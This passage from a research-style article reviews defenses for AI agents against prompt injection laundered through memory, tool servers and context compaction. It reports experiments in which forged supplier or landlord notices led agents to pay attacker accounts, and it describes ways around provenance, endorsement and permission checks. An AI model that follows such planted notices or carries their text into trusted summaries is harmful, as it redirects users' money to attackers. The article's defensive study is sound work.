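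The first result has a trivial exception, since a rule that refuses every action is safe. It also doesn't rule out derivation graphs. Louck writes that a system would count as an example of the new design if its derivation records carry an origin that rewording can't remove. Derivation records are vulnerable if a program reconstructs them from the text, or if they let a note become trusted when a link is missing, as MemLineage does by default.

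Louck then tested five approaches with eight models from six companies, mostly models from 2025. The table shows how often the attacker's action was carried out.

| Basis for allowing an action | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 68% |
| How trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation records | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that last for one session | 84% | 68% |
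| Fixed origin with endorsement | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that had proper support. The comparison somewhat favors the new design, because Louck wrote simplified rules to stand in for the rival systems. The rule in the fourth row, which represents CaMeL and FIDES, treats everything in memory as clean, so it can't stop an attack that starts there. The comparison did not include SPA, which saves labels along with each memory.

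Stricter versions of the rival methods were also inadequate. Louck changed the derivation rule to block actions whenever a note's history was unclear. The success rate of attacks through summarization fell from 78% to 0%, but 74% of attacks through trusted tools still worked, and the changed rule blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history. When a language model scored the text for signs of malice, the only setting that stopped all laundered attacks blocked everything. At settings that allowed all legitimate actions, at least 26% of attacks succeeded.

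Louck also ran the design on top of Mem0, which rewrites notes as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without the defense and in none with it. The labels survived the rewriting because the platform kept its own list of origins and never read them from the stored text.

The design depends on the platform labeling origin correctly. Louck assumes that the platform identifies each channel by secure means, such as requiring a tool to sign its responses, and never relies on a message's own description of its origin. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's output still gets a trusted label. The platform must also know which note supplied an account number. That tracking could fail if an agent pieces a number together from fragments in several notes, a problem Louck leaves open. The design restricts only actions, so false notes can still affect what the agent tells the user.

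### How trust can rise

A label that can only fall would eventually block most useful work. When Louck switched off endorsement, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed dropped from 96% to 77%. With endorsement on, the check before a payment goes like this:

1. Take the detail that matters for security, here the account number.
2. If no untrusted note supplied it, allow the payment.
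3. If at least two independent trusted parties confirm it, allow the payment.
4. If the user has freshly approved this exact payment, allow it once.
5. Otherwise refuse, and ask the user.

Two parties count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate organizations or administrative domains, and don't draw on the same data. The company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two services from one vendor could not.

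The user's approval covers one tool, one account, one amount and one occasion. If the account number changes between the approval and the payment, the approval is void. A user who gives a general instruction such as "pay this month's invoices" hasn't endorsed a particular account.

Suppose the company has designated its bank's account-checking service and the supplier's registered contact as trusted parties. The evidence for the new account number would count as follows.

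| Evidence | Endorsements |
|---|---|
| The notice on the web page | 0 |
| Nine copies of the notice on other websites | 0 |
| Two summaries of the notice in the agent's memory | 0 |
| A line in the notice reading "confirmed by the bank" | 0 |
| The company's payment system, repeating the number the agent entered | 0 |
| The bank's service confirms that the supplier holds the account | 1 |
| The registered contact confirms the number by phone | 1 |

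Only the last two rows raise the label, and together they are enough. The copies don't raise it because they are all external, and no number of untrusted sources adds up to a trusted one. Under the independence formula (noisy-OR), ten summaries of one page looked almost certain to be right, but here an attacker gains nothing by publishing a thousand copies instead of one.

The same rule ignores some evidence. If three unrelated newspapers reported that the supplier had changed banks, the report would very probably be true, but the newspapers would contribute no endorsements. That makes sense for a payment, because newspapers have no authority over the company's money.

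Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted parties. With two endorsements required, taking over one party never worked, and taking over two independent ones worked 67% of the time. Requiring three endorsements stopped the two-party attack. When the two compromised parties shared a domain, 67% of attacks succeeded if their endorsements were counted separately, and none did if they were counted as one. Louck suggests requiring more endorsers for large or irreversible actions, and the user's approval for the most dangerous ones.

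Hidden connections are harder to catch. If a clerk has copied the new account number from the web page into the supplier register, a check on domains would still count the register's entry as a proper endorsement. To catch this, the company would have to record where each register entry came from, which moves the problem of tracking origin from the agent's memory to the company's files.

User approval has a weakness too, because real users approve most of the requests they see. Both Louck and Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick the user into approving. A request that reads "Pay the supplier $50,000?" is easy to approve without checking. Adding "This account number comes from an unconfirmed web page" gives the user a reason to call and verify it. The platform can add that line because it has kept a record of where the number came from.

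Nobody has measured how often two independent trusted parties are available for routine business. Where they aren't, the agent has to ask.

### Servers that label their own data

A company that builds all its own tools can assign origin fairly easily. But many agents connect to tools on other people's servers through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard. The protocol already lets a server attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data or can also delete it. A proposal called SEP-1913 would extend these hints to the data that tools return.

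Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote the proposal. Morrow summarized it in November 2025 in the discussion of a related Model Context Protocol proposal, *SEP-1862*. His summary lists marks for sensitive data, private data, data from the outside world and signs of malicious activity, along with a field for the data's source. A server could label each search result separately.

Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, summarizes how the marks would spread:

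- The sensitivity level can rise during a session but never fall.
- Yes-or-no marks combine by union, so one "yes" among the inputs makes the result a "yes".
- The list of sources grows as data from different places comes together.

The first two rules work like the join in information-flow control, and would lead to the same label creep in long sessions.

Labeling each item separately is useful because one server often returns very different kinds of data. Microsoft describes an attack on a coding agent connected to GitHub. A stranger posts a request in a public project, asking for information from a private one, and an agent with access to both publishes the private data. If the request is labeled "untrusted" and the private project's contents are labeled "private", a policy can stop an agent that has read both from posting in public.

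The main objection is that servers would be labeling their own data. As the Model Context Protocol blog wrote in March 2026, "An untrusted server can lie." A server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files, so the protocol tells clients, the programs that connect to servers, to treat such descriptions, called hints, as untrusted unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during an earlier review what use a client could make of a hint it can't trust. The blog distinguishes hints, which may be wrong, from contracts, which software has to enforce, and says that anything that has to be true should be a contract.

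*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes making labels compulsory, including one for whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted. This would help with the many servers that provide no labels, but not with false labels. The paper acknowledges that an open market of tools would need some further way to establish trust in the labels.

A client can limit the damage by letting a server's label lower the trust in its data but never raise it above the level the client has set for that server. The client would then still treat the forged notice as external, even if the server that delivered it labeled it verified. A dishonest server could still block payments by labeling trustworthy data as untrustworthy, but it couldn't redirect them.

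SEP-1913 has moved slowly. It was a draft in March 2026, and the Model Context Protocol page for the group working on tool annotations still listed it as a draft in July. In late November, the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals did not include it.

### A summary in the user's place

The platform can get the origin wrong even when no server is dishonest. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in the study, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a message from the user. That summary can contain text from web pages, documents and attackers, which then appears to come from the person with the most authority in the conversation.

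This undermines defenses that derive permissions from what the user asked for. One such system, Progent, reads the user's request before any tool runs and writes a list of permitted tool calls, which a separate program enforces. Progent normally does this once per session. Fei and colleagues had it write a new list for each request, because agents with a fixed list completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with a new list for each request. But after a compaction, Progent treats the summary as the latest request.

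Their clearest test closely resembles the supplier case. A user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as a plain fact. After the conversation is compacted, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, its list allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the list and 59% with another. It never allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own words. In a follow-up that enforced the permissions written from the summary, an agent sent the money to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

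Two recent OpenAI models flagged 219 of the 220 injected instructions whose details they kept in their summaries. But they mostly left false data unflagged, because a forged account notice looks like a real one.

Fei and colleagues proved that no better summarizer or filter can fully solve this. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that a system accepts an account number from a legitimate notice, and *p*ₐ the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's notice. If the system sees only text, with no record of who wrote which part, then

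*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of legitimate notices must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forger imitates real notices perfectly, TV is 0 and the system accepts both equally often.

Their repair still lets the agent read the summary, but gives the permission system, Progent, only the user's words. The platform adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, it copies those messages word for word and signs the complete list in order. A gate checks the tags, the order and that no message is missing before passing the messages to Progent. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

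The order and number of messages matter because an attacker can tamper with a list even if every message in it is genuine. The attacker could replay last month's payment instruction, or leave out the message in which the user cancelled it.

Fei and colleagues ran 40 attacked AgentDojo tasks with different inputs to Progent and the agent.

| Progent reads | The agent reads | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
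|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's words, through the gate | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's words, through the gate | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's words, through the gate | User's words only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The attack in the fourth row also succeeded without compaction, so the gate had not introduced it. When a list of permissions still allowed the attacker's action, the user's request had not specified the recipient. The gate also withstood eight kinds of attack on its records in 608 trials. Its checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

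In October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex, whose reviewing program, Guardian, now attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle, and it gave Progent the same text as the gate did in all 40 tasks. But the filter accepted old or copied messages from a saved file that the agent could edit, while the gate refused them.

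The gate protects an account number only if the user has stated it. If an employee tells the agent to pay whatever account is listed in the supplier's latest notice, the employee's instruction is authentic, but the account number comes from the notice. The bound on text-only systems then applies again, and the company needs evidence of who wrote the notice, such as the supplier's digital signature.
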